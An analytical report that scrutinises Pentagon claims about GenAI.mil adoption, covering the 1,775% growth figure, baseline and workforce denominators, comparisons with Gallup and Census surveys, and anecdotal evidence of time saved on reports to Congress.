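Those numbers would also be for September, three months after Michael made his claim. By then the department had added two new models and the portal had had more time to spread, so daily use was probably lower in June.

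## What the 1,775% growth figure does and does not show

The 1,775% figure is arithmetically correct, but it is large mainly because the starting count was small. Growth to the same 1.5 million users ranges from 114% to 2,900%, depending on the earlier count used. The growth was also uneven, as GenAI.mil seems to have gained about two-thirds of those users in its first month, just after the department put it on everyone's computer and told them to use it.

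The calculation subtracts the starting count from the final count and divides the result by the starting count:

(1,500,000 − 80,000) ÷ 80,000 = 17.75, or 1,775%

The final count is 18.75 times the starting count, because growth of 100% already means doubling.

### How a year became six months

The 1,775% figure seems to have first appeared in the Department of War's news story about the special operations convention in May. The story put the rise at "roughly 1,420,000 users" across the department over "the past calendar year". Within days, Smith (2026) repeated the percentage as an increase "within a year" in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, written for ExecutiveGov, a trade site covering federal agencies.

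Smith dates the department's statement to Wednesday, 20 May. The day before, Emil Michael told senators that 1.4 million people had used the department's generative AI tools, which would make the increase 1,650%. The department may have rounded up or included people who used only other kinds of AI. Smith also reports that GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million users, which seems to leave up to 200,000 people on other tools, but the 1.3 million figure was probably out of date by then.

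Fortune put the percentage in a headline on 19 June. In the article, Rogelberg dated the 80,000 to December 2025 and the 1.5 million to "this month". Both counts were the same as in May, so the percentage was unchanged, but it now described growth over about six months. Rogelberg took the December date from Michael, who had given it at the Hudson Institute without mentioning a percentage in that answer.

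Shortening the period from a year to six months doubles the implied speed of growth. Growing to 18.75 times the original size takes a little over four doublings, so the number of users would have doubled about every 12 weeks over a year, or about every six weeks over six months. At the faster pace, the department would have had 28 million AI users by December 2026, about eight times the number of people in the department.

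### What other baselines give

With a baseline of 80,000, every 800 additional users add one percentage point to the growth figure, compared with every 7,000 for a baseline of 700,000. An error in a small baseline also changes the result more. If the true starting count was 70,000, the growth was 2,043%, and if it was 90,000, the growth was 1,567%. Changing the June count by 10,000 would move the result by only 12.5 points.

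Both counts were round numbers, so "1,775%" looks more exact than it is. If "about 80,000" means 75,000 to 85,000 and "about 1.5 million" means 1.45 million to 1.55 million, the growth could be from about 1,600% to 1,970%.

The growth figure depends much more on the kind of count used than on rounding. The table below uses other counts that officials gave. Its last column shows the percentage-point change in the share of staff, based on the workforce of 3.5 million that Michael cited in June.

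| Comparison | Users added | Growth | Change in share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 to 1.5 million | 1,420,000 | 1,775% | 41 points |
| 50,000 to 1.5 million | 1,450,000 | 2,900% | 41 points |
| 700,000 to 1.5 million | 800,000 | 114% | 23 points |
| 80,000 to 500,000 | 420,000 | 525% | 12 points |

With the department's more usual figure of three million staff, the changes in share would be 47, 48, 27 and 14 points.

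The 50,000 comes from Michael's remark in August 2025 that fewer than 50,000 people were using AI in their jobs. Measured from that figure, growth was at least 2,900% over nine and a half months. The two counts are not alike, because Michael was describing people who were using AI for work at the time, whereas the June total almost certainly included anyone who had ever logged in. The percentage also means little with a baseline this small. Starting from 50,000 instead of 80,000 adds 1,125 points to the growth rate, but the share of staff using AI rises by about 41 points either way.

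Measuring growth from the 700,000 people who had used NIPRGPT, the Air Force laboratory's chatbot, gives 114%. This comparison is fairer in one respect, because both user counts are cumulative. But it leaves out people who had used only the Army's or the Navy's tools. Including them would raise the baseline, and just 50,000 of them would reduce the growth to 100%. On the other hand, NIPRGPT had been available for 18 months and GenAI.mil for only six, so the 114% figure does not reflect how much faster the new portal spread.

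The comparison with 500,000 probably comes closest to what most people mean by growth in AI use at work. It assumes that the 80,000 were regular users and compares them with James Mazol's estimate of near-daily users in September 2026, which gives growth of 525%. If the 80,000 were using AI only weekly or monthly, the September estimate uses a stricter definition of a user, and 525% understates the growth. The later date raises the figure, however, because ChatGPT and Grok had joined the portal by then. The rough estimate of 440,000 near-daily users in June gives growth of 450%, and the low number of prompts sent in the spring suggests that even this may be too high.

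The baseline also limits how large the percentage can get. If all three million eligible people had logged in, growth from 700,000 would have been 329%, so a four-digit figure required a much lower baseline. GenAI.mil's own growth can't be expressed as a percentage because the portal had zero users before it opened.

### How the growth slowed after the first month

In January 2026 Michael appeared on a technology podcast hosted by the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil. According to the episode notes, *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026), GenAI.mil reached more than one million unique users in its first 30 days. The notes are not very reliable, since they also list Grok as one of the portal's models seven months before it was added. But the official count of 1.1 million on 2 February, the portal's 55th day, makes the claim believable.

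Combining that claim with the later official counts gives a rough idea of the pace.

| Period | New users | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 1,000,000 | 33,000 |
| Early January to 2 February 2026 | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 February to 23 April | 100,000 | 1,300 |
| 23 April to 12 June | 300,000 | 6,000 |

Officials rounded these counts, so the averages for the shorter periods could easily be off by half, but the drop after the first month is too large for rounding to explain. From 2 February to 12 June, the total rose 36%, from 1.1 million to 1.5 million, or about 7.5% a month. That would be good growth for most workplace software, but it is far below 1,775%.

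Growth was slowest in late winter. At the end of February, MeriTalk's *DOD Surpasses 1.1M AI Users, Preps New Model Rollouts* (2026) still reported 1.1 million users, the number a Pentagon official had given more than three weeks earlier. By then five of the six military branches had announced GenAI.mil as their standard tool, but the announcements brought in few new users that month, perhaps because most people who respond to such messages had already logged in.

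The faster growth from late April has several possible causes. According to DefenseScoop, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in Michael's office, told a conference on 23 April that staff had built 100,000 agents in about two weeks. Agents give people who don't care for a general chatbot a reason to try the portal, since a colleague can build one for their task. Glassman also said that the department had lost experienced staff and that the conflict with Iran was adding to everyone's work. Busy people may be more willing to try a tool meant to save time.

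The published total barely changed over the summer. It was almost 1.7 million at the start of July, and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) still gave 1.7 million on 1 September, though that figure was probably out of date by then.

### Why so many people logged in at once

A jump like this is to be expected when an organization opens a new tool to everybody on the same day. Curious staff try it immediately, and after that the total can grow only as fast as the remaining staff become interested or newcomers arrive. The jump shows that a great many people were willing to try the portal, but it is much weaker evidence of how many found it useful.

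The defense secretary ordered staff to log in, and DefenseScoop reported that they also got a pop-up on launch day with the line "I want YOU to use AI" below a link. Some people must have opened the site only because they were told to, but nobody has published an estimate of how many. Others may have already wanted to use it and taken the order as permission.

The pressure continued after the launch. In April, Glassman said the department was encouraging staff to use the portal and they were "pressurized to use it". He may have meant pressure from their workload as much as from their bosses, since he had just called the department a "highly pressurized environment" because of Iran. But he also told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything in GenAI.mil, which points more clearly to pressure from leaders.

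Some of the new users had moved from NIPRGPT, which closed three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. If all 700,000 people who had ever used NIPRGPT had logged in to the new portal, they would have made up nearly half of the 1.5 million. The real number must be lower, because some had left the department and others had tried NIPRGPT once and lost interest. If only 80,000 regular users had switched, they would have made up about 5%.

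How much these transfers distort the growth rate depends on who was counted in the baseline. Someone who appears in both counts adds nothing to the growth. But if the 80,000 included only regular users, an airman who had occasionally used NIPRGPT would have been left out of the baseline and then counted as a new AI user after logging in to GenAI.mil. So would someone who had been using a public chatbot at work without permission. Both would raise the count even if they used AI no more than before.

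Later closures can't have affected the June figure. The Chief Digital and AI Office moved the policy search functions of an older tool, GAMECHANGER, to the portal on 26 June (CDAO, 2026), two weeks after Michael spoke.

Michael attributes the growth to staff who already wanted to use AI at work but found the department getting in their way. At the Hudson Institute, he said they hadn't known where to find it or what they could use it for, and that the rules were unclear. He said they knew what AI could do from using it at home, so "we just put it in front of them". Before the launch, DefenseScoop reported, he told reporters that officials would soon start giving AI tools to some or all of the department's three million users, and predicted that people would begin learning to use the tools once they had them.

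There is good evidence for much of this. NIPRGPT gained an average of about 39,000 users a month over its 18 months, while GenAI.mil gained about a million in its first month, roughly 25 times as many. Chatbots had gradually become more familiar in the meantime, but the sudden change in December 2025 was that everyone got access to the same approved site. Until then, according to DefenseScoop, the rules had "largely been fragmented" between the services. An Army logistics officer who wanted help with a memo in November 2025 could reasonably have wondered which chatbot was allowed, but a month later the answer would have been obvious.

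Familiarity with chatbots from home helps explain how a million people could start within weeks when so few had been trained. Gemini on the portal worked much like the public version, so most of them could probably begin by typing a question. Familiarity is less useful for explaining the timing, because people had been using chatbots privately for years.

On the same day, the department improved access, simplified the rules and ordered people to log in, so the user counts alone can't separate those effects or confirm Michael's explanation. The Coast Guard might offer a rough comparison, since its personnel could reportedly access GenAI.mil but belong to another department, outside the defense secretary's order. Heavy use there would suggest that access mattered more than the order, but light use would be harder to interpret because the Coast Guard was developing its own chatbot.

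Login records could provide a better test. If most people who first logged in during December were still using the portal in March, they had probably found a use for it. If most never returned, the order, the pop-up and curiosity would explain much of the rise. The department could check this using the accounts it already counts, but it doesn't appear to have published the result.

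## Whether fewer than half of Pentagon staff used AI

Probably fewer than half of Pentagon staff had used GenAI.mil by June 2026, but the share was so close to half that a small change in who counts as staff would reverse the answer. A share just under half does not indicate slow uptake. In surveys that spring, about half of US workers reported using AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, a level that had taken years to reach. The department did less well on regular use. Its share of near-daily users was about the same as the national share, even though the defense secretary had told everyone to use AI every day.

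### The 43% and the workforce figure behind it

For Fortune's 43%, Rogelberg divided Emil Michael's 1.5 million users by a workforce of about 3.5 million, the number Michael had also given at the Hudson Institute:

1,500,000 ÷ 3,500,000 ≈ 0.43, or 43%

Rogelberg concluded that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI. The 1.5 million figure almost certainly included everyone who had ever logged in, so "43% had used the portal at least once" would be more accurate.

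A month earlier, the Department of War had used a smaller workforce figure. Its news story about the special operations convention reported about 1.5 million users "out of the 3 million", or half. The number of users was the same, so the seven-point difference comes entirely from the workforce figure.

Fortune later switched to the smaller workforce figure too. On 1 September, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of three million, or 57%. With the same denominator in both months, the share rose by six or seven points over the summer, but readers who compared the two Fortune articles could conclude that it rose by 14.

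| Count | Share of 3 million | Share of 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million users (June) | 50% | 43% |
| 1.7 million users (September) | 57% | 49% |
| 500,000 power users (September) | 17% | 14% |

The shares in the first two rows are above or below half depending on the denominator, but the share in the third hardly changes. If James Mazol's estimate of half a million power users is right, about one person in six or seven used the portal nearly every day.

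By late September, "under half" was probably out of date with either denominator. Graham reported more than two million users in one week, which is at least 57% of 3.5 million. It doesn't matter here whether that count was actually weekly or cumulative, unless the department counted some people twice.

### How many people work for the department

Official headcounts total about 2.9 million troops and civilians. The military figures in the table below are from USAFacts' *How many troops are in the US military?*, and the civilian figure is from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

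| Group | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty troops | 1,340,000 | Fiscal year 2025 |
| National Guard and reserves | 766,600 | Fiscal year 2025 |
| Civilian employees | 793,000 | January 2025 |
| Total | 2,899,600 | |

Michael's 1.5 million users would be 52% of that total. More recent numbers would change the result only slightly. The department's fiscal 2026 budget request was for 2,067,700 active, reserve and Guard personnel, according to the defense publisher Janes. That is about 39,000 fewer than USAFacts counted, which would leave the share at 52%. The civilian workforce has probably shrunk since January 2025, because the Trump administration cut federal jobs that year. If the department lost 50,000 civilians, the share would rise to 53%.

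The department's usual figure of three million is therefore about right for troops and civilians, while Michael's 3.5 million is about 600,000 too high. He may have been speaking loosely, or he may have included contractors, whom GAO describes as part of the department's workforce. If he did, Rogelberg was wrong to call all 3.5 million "employees" but chose the better denominator, because contractors can use GenAI.mil and the department presumably counts them when they log in.

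Dividing by 2.9 million has the opposite problem, since it leaves contractors out of the workforce but counts them among the users. The error matters because the result is so close to half. Half of 2.9 million is 1.45 million, so if more than 50,000 of the 1.5 million users, or one in 30, were contractors or people who had since left the department, fewer than half of its current troops and civilians had used the portal. If one in ten were, the share was about 47%.

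The department doesn't appear to have published how many contractors have used GenAI.mil, or how many could. But one in 30 would be a small share for a portal that has been open to contractors since its first day, especially as the total also includes users who have since left the military. So Fortune's "under half" was probably right for June, though the share of current staff may well have been closer to 50% than to 43%.

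A headcount also gives a part-time reservist the same weight as a full-time analyst. More than a quarter of the 2.9 million are in the National Guard or reserves. Even members of the Selected Reserve, which the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* describes as the part of the reserves that trains regularly, mostly serve part-time. Reservists make up an especially large part of the Army, which had 502,800 reserve troops and 458,100 on active duty in March 2026, according to USAFacts.

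A reservist on duty one weekend a month could easily have tried GenAI.mil once by June but could hardly use it for military work every day. Part-time service therefore distorts the share of power users more than the share who had ever logged in. If all half a million power users were full-time, they would be 23% of the 2.1 million active-duty troops and civilians. That is an upper limit because some power users are probably contractors.

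### Staff without desk work, and AI outside the portal

Many of the department's people have little paperwork that a chatbot could help with, so those who don't use GenAI.mil aren't necessarily resisting it. According to GAO, the department's civilian jobs include caring for wounded service members and maintaining weapon systems, as well as managing accounts. Many enlisted troops spend most of their day on vehicles, aircraft or ships.

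There doesn't appear to be a public count of staff who have regular access to a networked computer, or of those whose work suits the tool. A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists of routine, document-heavy tasks in areas such as contracting and human resources. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that description, which probably applies more to headquarters staff than to motor pool staff. But mechanics also fill in forms and write performance reviews, so the number of people with no use for the portal may be small.

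If a quarter of the 2.9 million had no suitable work and none of them had logged in, the 1.5 million users would be about 69% of everyone else. But some of that quarter must have logged in because the defense secretary had told them to, so the share of desk workers who used it would be lower.

Counting only GenAI.mil users also leaves out people who use other AI tools at work. The Maven Smart System, for example, has about 100,000 users, but they would add only about three percentage points to the share even if none of them had ever used GenAI.mil.

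People who work mainly with secret material may account for a larger gap, because they can't use the portal for much of their work. Harper reported that Mazol said the department would also put commercial models on its secret and top secret networks. Until it does, an intelligence analyst who works on a computer all day could have little reason to open GenAI.mil.

People can use some kinds of AI without logging in to anything. At the special operations convention, Michael divided the department's use of AI into enterprise, intelligence and warfighting levels, and called warfighting the most important. GenAI.mil belongs to the enterprise level. Its user count leaves out a soldier whose drone steers itself with AI, even though that soldier may depend on AI more than a colleague who is counted for once asking Gemini to shorten an email.

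The share of staff who used any AI at work was somewhat higher than all the GenAI.mil figures, unless Michael's 1.5 million already included users of other tools.

### Why the business figures are not comparable

Rogelberg compared the Pentagon with American companies, only 19.5% of which were using AI in May 2026. The comparison doesn't work because the Pentagon's 43% is a share of people, while the 19.5% is a share of businesses.

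The business figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). In May the bureau asked them whether "this business" had used AI in any of its business functions in the last two weeks. A company with 10,000 employees answers yes if its marketing team used a chatbot, and its answer counts as much as that of a bakery with three staff. The Pentagon would also answer yes if it were surveyed, so its adoption rate by this measure would be 100%.

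The share of firms that use AI can differ greatly from the share of workers who do. Suppose a town has nine firms with 10 workers each, none of whom use AI, and one firm with 910 workers, half of whom do. Then 10% of the firms and about 46% of the workers use AI.

The national figures show a similar gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports results from a longer version of the survey that ran from November 2025 to January 2026. Firms that had used AI in a business function made up 18% of firms and employed 32% of workers. Staff used AI for their own tasks at 23% of firms, which employed 41% of workers. The worker percentages don't measure how many people use AI, since they include every employee of a firm where anyone does.

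In late 2025, a Gallup survey of workers found that 46% used AI at work at least a few times a year, two and a half times the share of firms that reported using it at about the same time. Part of the difference is that Gallup's workers could count any use in the past year, while the Census Bureau asks firms about only two weeks. Managers who answer for a whole firm also may not know whether their staff use AI. The working paper found that workers sometimes use AI for their tasks at firms that haven't formally adopted it.

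Rogelberg also cited Goldman Sachs's March 2026 AI Adoption Tracker, which found that about 80% of companies were not using AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI is saving workers up to an hour a day* that Goldman's figure of fewer than 19% of establishments using AI came from the same Census survey, so it isn't separate evidence.

Business use of AI was not falling either, though Rogelberg's remark that the rate "ticked down" to 19.5% might suggest it was. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for the period ending 3 May and a range of 17% to 20% since December. A change of a few tenths of a point between two rounds of a sample survey is weak evidence of a decline. By early October the rate had reached 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that charts the bureau's data.

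Large firms are closer to the Pentagon in size, but their figures are also percentages of firms rather than staff. In the spring, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, and their average had risen to 40.7% by October, according to Willison's analysis. Comparing these figures with the Pentagon's 43% doesn't show that the department was slightly ahead of big business, just as the 19.5% figure doesn't show that it was far ahead of business in general.

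The share of firms that report using AI also depends heavily on the question and the sample. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms answered yes that September. By February 2026, after the Bureau had broadened the question, about 30% did. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. The Pentagon could therefore look well ahead of business or well behind it, depending on which survey is used for comparison.

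### What surveys of workers show

Gallup's surveys are a much better comparison because they ask people how often they use AI in their jobs. Gallup publishes the shares who use it daily, at least a few times a week, and at least a few times a year, and each broader share includes the more frequent users. The results since August 2025 come from Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*; Fortune (2026); Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*; Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026); and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

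| Survey | Daily | A few times a week or more | A few times a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 10% | 23% | 45% |
| Late 2025 | 12% | About 25% | 46% |
| February 2026 | 13% | 28% | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 15% | 30% | 52% |
| August 2026 | 16% | 32% | 53% |

The last column is the closest match to the Pentagon's cumulative count. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US workers used AI at least a few times a year, while 43% to 50% of the Pentagon's workforce had used GenAI.mil by June. The department was therefore at or slightly below the national level.

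The two measures differ in ways that partly cancel out. Gallup's threshold is higher. A worker who tried a chatbot once and gave up shouldn't say that they use AI a few times a year, but the Pentagon's count includes that person permanently. However, Gallup's respondents could count any AI tool, including a public chatbot on their own phone, while the Pentagon's figure covers a single website that had been open for six months. Gallup also relies on people's memories and their idea of what AI is.

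The Pentagon's 14% to 17% for near-daily use in September is almost the same as Gallup's 16% for daily use in August. But Mazol's phrase was "pretty much every day", which might include people who would tell Gallup they used AI a few times a week. In that case the department would be behind, since 32% of US workers used AI at least a few times a week.

The department was probably further behind in the spring. The prompt totals up to mid-May imply that 9% to 10% of the workforce used GenAI.mil on an average working day if each user sent two prompts, and about 4% if each sent five. Gallup found 13% using AI daily in February and 15% in the second quarter. The share of Pentagon staff who used GenAI.mil every day must have been lower still, since the daily total also includes occasional users.

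The type of work could explain some of this. In August 2026, daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but between 8% and 17% in Gallup's seven other industries. A rate of 14% to 17% would be reasonably good for a workforce that includes infantry, nurses and mechanics as well as accountants, but it would put an insurance company well behind its competitors.

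In Gallup's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis reports that 43% of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025. That is the same percentage Rogelberg calculated for the Pentagon six months later. About half of these users, or 21% of all public-sector employees, used AI daily or several times a week. In the private sector, a slightly smaller share of employees used AI overall (41%), but a larger share used it that often (25%).

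Makridis's figures combine federal and state employees and date from around the time GenAI.mil opened. Makridis notes that white-collar work is more common in the public sector than the private, so an average government worker probably has more use for a chatbot than an average soldier. A 2026 survey of the department's own staff would be a better comparison, especially if it covered tools other than GenAI.mil, but there doesn't appear to be a public one.

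The Pentagon compares much less favorably on another of Makridis's measures. In public-sector organizations that had adopted AI, 88% of employees whose managers strongly supported its use were using it at least a few times a year, as were 78% of those whose managers gave little support. The Pentagon had adopted AI by June 2026, and its leadership strongly supported its use. It would have needed about 2.3 million users out of three million to match even the lower figure.

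Frequent use was also much higher in those organizations, at 65% among employees with strong support from their managers and 37% among those with little. But Gallup identified these organizations by asking employees whether their organization had adopted AI. A mechanic who had never noticed an announcement about AI could have answered no and been left out, which would raise the rate for the rest. The Pentagon's denominator includes everybody, whether or not they know that GenAI.mil exists. Gallup also measured support from immediate managers, which is different from an order from the defense secretary.

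### What Brookings found in the rest of the government

Rogelberg also cited a study by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, as evidence of "a slower adoption story" in government. The study doesn't measure how many federal employees use AI, and most of its data exclude the Pentagon.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) relies mainly on the lists of AI "use cases" that agencies must report to the White House budget office. A use case is a particular application of AI, such as a system that helps process benefit claims. The study combines the 2023 to 2025 lists with federal job advertisements, official memoranda, public comments to the White House science office, and 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies.

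The number of reported use cases grew from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025, including a 69% increase from 2024 to 2025. Five large agencies accounted for over half of them in each of the three years. The 11 small agencies that reported in 2025 had 60, about 2% of the total. Nearly 60% of the projects whose stage agencies reported were still pilots or hadn't started operating.

These findings show that AI projects are concentrated in large agencies, not that adoption is slow. Brookings concluded that both the scope and the pace of adoption had "accelerated significantly" over three years, though it found that staff shortages, a cautious culture, purchasing rules and public distrust were holding agencies back. Some of the growth probably reflects clearer reporting instructions. The lists are also inconsistent, because some offices entered ordinary statistical programming languages as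 AI and others didn't.

The Defense Department is exempt from reporting, according to the study's first footnote, so GenAI.mil isn't in these totals. Even without the exemption, the portal might have appeared as a single use case, the same as a pilot with 20 users. An agency could also double its use cases without adding many users.

The interviews are more relevant to the Pentagon than the lists are. Technologists who had turned pilots into larger projects told Brookings that it helped when a supervisor explicitly let them experiment, and that White House directives had often given them cover. Pete Hegseth's order may have given cautious Pentagon staff similar cover. The interviews included too few people to show how common these experiences were.

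### Slow or fast for six months

Rogelberg acknowledged that AI use at the Pentagon was "surging" but described it as "struggling in ways that mirror wider adoption problems" at large companies. The number of people who tried GenAI.mil doesn't support the second description. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of US workers who used AI at least a few times a year rose six points, from 46% to 52%. The Pentagon's share rose 23 points over roughly the same period, even with the 700,000 people who had used NIPRGPT as the starting point and 3.5 million as the denominator. The share among all public-sector workers had taken a year and a half to rise from 28% to 43%.

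This comparison favours the Pentagon somewhat. Gallup tracks whether people use AI at all, whereas the department counted visitors to a new site, some of whom had already used another service's chatbot or a public one. The launch also produced much of the rise. The first million users arrived within about a month and made up 29% of a 3.5 million workforce. The next half million took five months and added 14 percentage points. Even that slower pace, nearly three points a month, was faster than the national rate of about one.

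Between 43% and 50% of Pentagon staff tried GenAI.mil in six months, which was fast for an organization this large and varied. Many of them serve part-time or rarely sit at a desk, so it would have been more surprising if everyone had logged in.

Regular use is a better basis for Fortune's doubts. More than nine months after Hegseth's order, and after ChatGPT and Grok had arrived, one of his officials estimated that about half a million people used AI nearly every day. Roughly five in six Pentagon staff therefore didn't use it that often, including some 1.2 million who had already tried the portal.

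## Evidence that GenAI.mil saved time or produced good work

GenAI.mil has probably saved many people some time, but the department doesn't appear to have published any measurement of the time saved or the quality of the resulting work. Officials have mainly offered two anecdotes about reports to Congress and a count of custom agents. If the more dramatic anecdote held for about 1,400 reports a year, the saving would equal the work of about 131 full-time employees, a tiny share of a workforce of three million. Small savings on everyday tasks could add up to far more, but there is even less public evidence about those.

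### Why a user count doesn't measure output

Suppose all 50 people in a contracting office use a chatbot on the same day. Thirty of them save 20 minutes each because it drafts routine emails well. The other 20 ask it about purchasing rules and lose 30 minutes each tracking down mistakes in its answers. The office has 100% adoption but has saved no time, because it gained 600 minutes and lost 600.

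Regular use is still some evidence of value, because people tend to drop tools that waste their time. That evidence is weaker at the Pentagon, where the defense secretary told everyone to use AI every day. People can also like a tool that doesn't make them faster, perhaps because correcting a draft is more pleasant than writing one from scratch.

Jacob Glassman, the deputy assistant secretary who described the 100,000 agents in April, told DefenseScoop that the share of staff using the portal was "an interesting indicator", but that he was "interested in seeing the efficiencies that come out". He doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all of those gains, and compared the problem to measuring what people gained when PCs and Microsoft Word replaced typewriters.

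He has a point about the total effect, because word processors changed how often people revised a document and who typed it, and no simple comparison captures all of that. But an office could easily have timed the same letter on both machines, and it could now time a memo written with and without GenAI.mil. According to GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026), the department's January 2026 strategy directed it to use metrics that assess how new AI capabilities affect the mission, which requires more than adoption figures.

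### Michael's 200-hour report

Emil Michael gave his best-known example of time saved in the same answer as his figure of 1.5 million users. He was imitating employees discovering what the tool could do. In the example, as DefenseScoop quoted it, an employee who has to report to Congress every year loads "all the papers" into the chatbot and has it draft a report in five hours that "would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time".

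Michael's figures would mean a time saving of 97.5%, but the 200 hours are an estimate of how long the drafting would have taken without AI. He didn't name the report, the office or anyone who had timed the work, and he may have meant the numbers only as an illustration.

It's also unclear whether the five hours are one employee's working time or the time from start to finish. A chatbot can write a draft in minutes, so the figure presumably includes some human work, such as collecting the papers and asking for changes. Michael didn't say whether it includes checking the draft against those papers.

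Reporters made the claim sound firmer. Constantin wrote that work that had required 200 hours "can now be completed in five hours", although Michael had talked about drafting it. Rogelberg turned one example into a general result by writing that, according to Michael, AI had "exponentially" cut the time needed to produce these reports.

GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) describes how the department handles its reports to Congress, and drafting is only part of that work. The legislative affairs office first finds each requirement in new laws and committee reports and assigns it to part of the department. This took three to six months. After an office writes its report, other parts of the department review and sign it. Faster drafting doesn't shorten either stage, although a chatbot might help search the legislation.

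The department also has no good baseline for comparison. GAO found that the department had limited data on the time and resources spent on reporting, and recommended that it set performance measures and collect data to track them. The department agreed in 2022, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

Under a rule from 2011, offices estimate the cost of preparing each report and print the estimate on the cover. But the estimate leaves out the department-wide review, and officials told GAO that the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on the numbers each office enters.

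Michael's example could still be roughly right for some reports. An annual report often has the same structure as last year's and draws on existing documents, which suits a language model. A team that used to spend weeks summarizing program files might well get a usable draft in a day. The saving would be much smaller for a report where staff spend most of their time finding out what happened and getting other offices to agree on the wording.

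### What the savings could add up to

Rogelberg put the number of reports that Congress required from the department at about 1,400 in 2020, citing GAO. If every one of them saved 195 hours a year, the total would be:

1,400 × 195 = 273,000 hours

This is about 131 full-time years, at 2,080 hours a year (52 forty-hour weeks). Spread across three million people, it is about five and a half minutes each per year.

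The calculation assumes that AI drafts need no more checking than human ones. They may well need more, because a language model can invent a plausible figure or source, and the person checking the draft didn't write it, so they don't know where each claim came from. The extra hours in the left-hand column below are assumptions.

| Extra checking and correction per report | Net hours saved per report | Full-time years saved |
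|---|---|---|
| None | 195 | 131 |
| 40 hours | 155 | 104 |
| 100 hours | 95 | 64 |
| 150 hours | 45 | 30 |

The number of reports is also uncertain. GAO counted 1,429 new requirements for written reports or briefings in fiscal year 2020, up from 513 in 2000. Some requirements apply once, some apply every year, and some apply only if a particular event occurs. This last group made up about two-thirds of the department's active requirements. The department could therefore owe Congress more or fewer than 1,400 reports in a given year.

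The 131 years are an upper bound only if Michael's example is the best case and the count of reports is about right. A long technical study might take thousands of hours, and using AI on it might save far more than 195 hours. But even if the true total were ten times as large, it would be about 1,300 full-time years, less than 0.05% of the workforce's time.

Reports to Congress are only a small part of the department's paperwork. In September, Harper reported James Mazol's estimate of half a million power users. If each of them saved one minute per working day, they would save about 1.9 million hours over a year of 230 working days, or roughly 920 full-time years. That is roughly seven times the estimate for all the reports to Congress. At ten minutes a day, they would save about 9,200 full-time years.

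So the case for GenAI.mil depends much more on emails, performance reviews and meeting notes than on Michael's example. It is also very sensitive to small measurement errors. If people think they save ten minutes a day but spend eight minutes on corrections, they actually save only two.

Evidence from other workplaces is mixed. Rogelberg reported analysts' finding that AI saved workers up to an hour a day, but with little or no increase in productivity because too few people used it. "Up to an hour" is the largest saving, not the average. Rogelberg also cited an April 2026 survey by WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the work manually, and only 9% trusted AI for complex tasks. WalkMe has an interest in the subject because it helps companies get staff to use software. Neither result measures how well the tools work at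 the Pentagon.

### "The best report we've written in the past five years"

At the same April conference, Glassman described a team that owed Congress a report but had fewer people than usual to write it. He told them to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can". About a week later, he said, they told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years".

This is better evidence than Michael's example in one respect, because people who knew the earlier reports were comparing them with a real new one. But they were judging their own work and speaking to a senior official who had told them to use the tool. Glassman didn't identify the report, so outsiders can't compare it with earlier versions or ask the congressional staff who received it for their opinion.

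He also didn't say how many hours the work took. "About a week" is the time from his instruction to the team's answer, and he didn't say how long they usually took. They may have worked late that week, or already had most of the material. He didn't say how much of the draft they had to correct.

The staff shortage also makes the comparison harder. Glassman said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through the Deferred Resignation Program, which paid federal employees to leave. A smaller team spends fewer hours on a report even without AI, especially if it cuts interviews or skips a round of revision. An official who compared this year's hours with last year's could easily credit the chatbot with hours the department saved by having fewer people.

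The effects of the cuts are uncertain. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that 22 of 40 parts of the department had planned civilian staff reductions in at least one fiscal year from 2023 to 2025, and recommended that the department assess lessons from the reductions to better understand their impact. Without that assessment, it's hard to tell whether AI made up for the missing staff or some of the work went undone.

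Glassman told DefenseScoop that he had used GenAI.mil every day for five months and couldn't recall once wishing that he hadn't. His account is credible evidence that the tool is useful to a senior official, but his staff presumably check much of what reaches his desk.

### What 100,000 agents can prove

The agent count is stronger evidence that people experimented with GenAI.mil than that they got more done. On 10 March 2026, the department introduced a tool for building agents without writing code, MeriTalk reported. Building an agent can take little more than writing instructions such as "turn my notes into an award recommendation" and attaching a few examples. People might use an agent every day or never open it again after building it.

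The speed of the growth is also uncertain. Glassman said on 23 April that staff had built 100,000 agents "two weeks later", but he may have been counting from when the Chief Digital and AI Office began releasing its own agents. Constantin said it took under five weeks. The tool for building agents had been available for just over six weeks when Glassman spoke.

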